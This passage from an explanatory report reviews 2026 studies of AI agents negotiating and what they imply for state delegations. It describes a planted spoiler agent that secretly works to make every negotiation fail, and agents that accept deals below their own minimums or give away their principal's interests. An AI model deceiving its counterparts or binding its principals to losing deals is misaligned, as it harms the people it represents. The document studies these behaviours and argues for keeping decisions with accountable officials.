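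More accurate estimates did not always lead to more agreement. The lead party's direct guesses were almost as accurate on average as the estimates from offers and messages (a mean squared error of 163 against 159), but led to full agreement about half as often. The estimates from offers alone produced the second-highest rate of full agreement, although they were the least accurate, at 189. In 97% of runs without explicit estimates, someone proposed a deal that at least five parties could accept, but only 76% of runs ended in one, so many of the failures came after a workable deal had been proposed.

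Konishi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the parties speak sincerely and does not yet infer reservation values. State A could therefore learn B's priorities exactly and still make an offer that B would refuse.

### Knowing the priorities and failing to trade on them

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested how AI agents use good information about the other side's priorities. Agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The main runs used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, with 100 negotiations per condition. The researchers also studied the agents' written reasoning to see what the agents believed.

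By the middle of the talks, buyers who had the list were more than 70% accurate about what mattered most to the seller. Since the list contained the answer, this mostly shows that they understood it. Agents without the list also did better than chance. In the results below, 0 is the worst deal an agent could accept and 1 is its ideal.

| Who had the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
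|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Sellers who knew the buyer's priorities did worse than sellers who did not. The informed sellers used this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted and seldom asked for anything valuable in return. State A would make the same mistake if it learned that State B cared most about confidentiality and granted it without asking for deeper testing in return.

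The first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than the agents' own preferences did. Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to name something it would give and something it wanted before every offer. The deals were no more efficient, and among informed pairs the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. Agents could write a sensible trade for one turn, but the two sides' plans interfered with each other. The information still helped pairs reach deals closer to the point where neither agent could gain without the other losing.

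### Spotting a party that wants no deal

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, found a similar gap between knowledge and action in talks among five AI agents. The same five agents negotiated 20 times in a row, each time over five new issues, and a deal needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, so in effect no deal could meet its reservation value. At least one possible deal always met the minimums of the other four, and they could pass it without the fifth agent's vote.

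After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted one another and carried the scores into the next. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, between 82.5% and 100% of their assessments ranked the spoiler as the least trustworthy. The scores alone did not significantly increase agreement. Agreement rose only when the researchers also told the agents how to use them. With those instructions, Grok-4.1-Fast reached agreement in up to 68.5% of negotiations in one setting, compared with 45.5% without trust scores.

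To check whether the instructions had only improved the scores, the researchers gave Grok agents the scores that others had formed without instructions. In the same setting, instructions raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points even with these scores, so the uninstructed agents already had useful information but had not acted on it. Random scores with the same instructions produced no significant gain. Gemini-2.5-Flash formed the most accurate scores but benefited less from them.

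The agents' reasoning shows how acceptable deals failed. Some agents voted against a proposal from a party they trusted because they hoped for something better in a later round. Others expected the spoiler to vote no and concluded that the deal would fail, although their own votes would have been enough to pass it. Delegations to an ISO/IEC committee could make the same mistake about a country that always objects. Under a unanimity rule, identifying the spoiler would not make the deal pass, though it could save the others time.

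A high agreement rate also does not guarantee good deals. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal in 99.5% of the baseline negotiations, but in 67.8% at least one agent accepted less than its own minimum. A delegation should not let such an agent make commitments on its behalf.

### When more information makes agents greedier

Other agents use what they know about a counterpart only too well. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in three settings. In the trading task, two agents exchanged two kinds of goods. In the bargaining task, a buyer and a seller haggled over one item. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price at the same time. Agents knew only their own values, or also how the others ranked the goods or one another's values, or the exact figures. (In the bargaining task, the middle level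 told them only whether a profitable price existed.)

The table gives the share of the greatest possible total gain that agents achieved when they knew rankings and when they knew exact values.

| | Rankings | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, trading | 98% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, trading | 72% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, auction | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, auction | 95% | 64% |
| Grok 4.7, auction | 97% | 62% |

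A negotiator that knows the exact values can work out which trades are worth making and also how hard it can push. In markets that gave the second agent more room to push, GPT-6 Sol agents made an average of 0.63 counteroffers per negotiation that raised their own gain while shrinking the total without exact values, and 1.50 with them. In the auctions, exact values led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less, so they missed trades that would have benefited both. In the bargaining task, when talks could last four messages, exact values raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the evenness of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, where 1 is an equal split.

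GPT-6 Sol needed only a ranking to capture nearly all the available gain, so not all AI models share the failure seen in the car sales to turn known priorities into trades. But the trading task was simpler than the car sales, with two goods instead of ten terms. When Erdogan and colleagues raised the number of goods to ten, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings.

The trading results give some support to delegations exchanging rankings before points when there are few issues. They also suggest that a mediator could help. Outcomes were close to the best possible when a mediator that aimed for the greatest total gain received the exact values and proposed the deal, but rivals would have to trust the mediator with those values.

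### Using the tools in real talks

The experiments are evidence about software that a delegation might use, not about how states behave. The researchers gave each agent a fixed table of points or values, which a government whose ministries disagree does not have. The results also varied by model. Exact information lowered the total gain for GPT-6 Sol and raised it for Claude Sonnet 5, and nobody knows which model, if either, a foreign ministry would resemble.

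Research on AI in actual foreign policy is scarce. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 research records, mostly titles and abstracts, and found 12 papers that evaluated AI for statecraft. Five dealt with real-world matters such as military decisions and territorial disputes, and seven with stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. Governments may also have run secret tests that this kind of search would not find.

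Pozniak and Sania argue that the usual kind of benchmark cannot work here. States hide and misrepresent their preferences, so there is often no agreed answer to score a system against. They also pursue several aims at once, and what counts as success is partly a political choice. Records of real negotiations would help most, but states are least willing to release them. Allied ministries may also rely on the same few models and so make the same errors. A proposer could then misjudge several countries at once, and asking its allies for a second opinion would not reveal the mistake.

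Their alternative is to test AI on narrow tasks and leave every decision to an official who is accountable for it. One task is to map each party's goals and constraints. Evaluators would check whether the map covers all the parties, cites its sources and marks what is uncertain. They would also compare how well officials alone, the AI system alone, and the two together do the task.

Such a map could pass all these checks and still be wrong about what a counterpart privately wants. Because a delegation knows its own government's priorities, it could ask the system to estimate them from public material alone and compare the answer with the truth. The system might do worse on a more secretive government, but the delegation would also learn how much rivals could work out about its own government's priorities by the same means.

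A delegation with a good estimate still has to decide what to ask for in return for each concession. Experience with the car-sale template suggests that filling in a form before each offer is not enough. The delegation could rehearse several rounds ahead, with colleagues playing the counterpart under each likely set of priorities and at more than one reservation value. State A, for example, would prepare both for a B that would settle for 50 points and for one that needs 62. A could then test its estimate by offering B a choice of packages.
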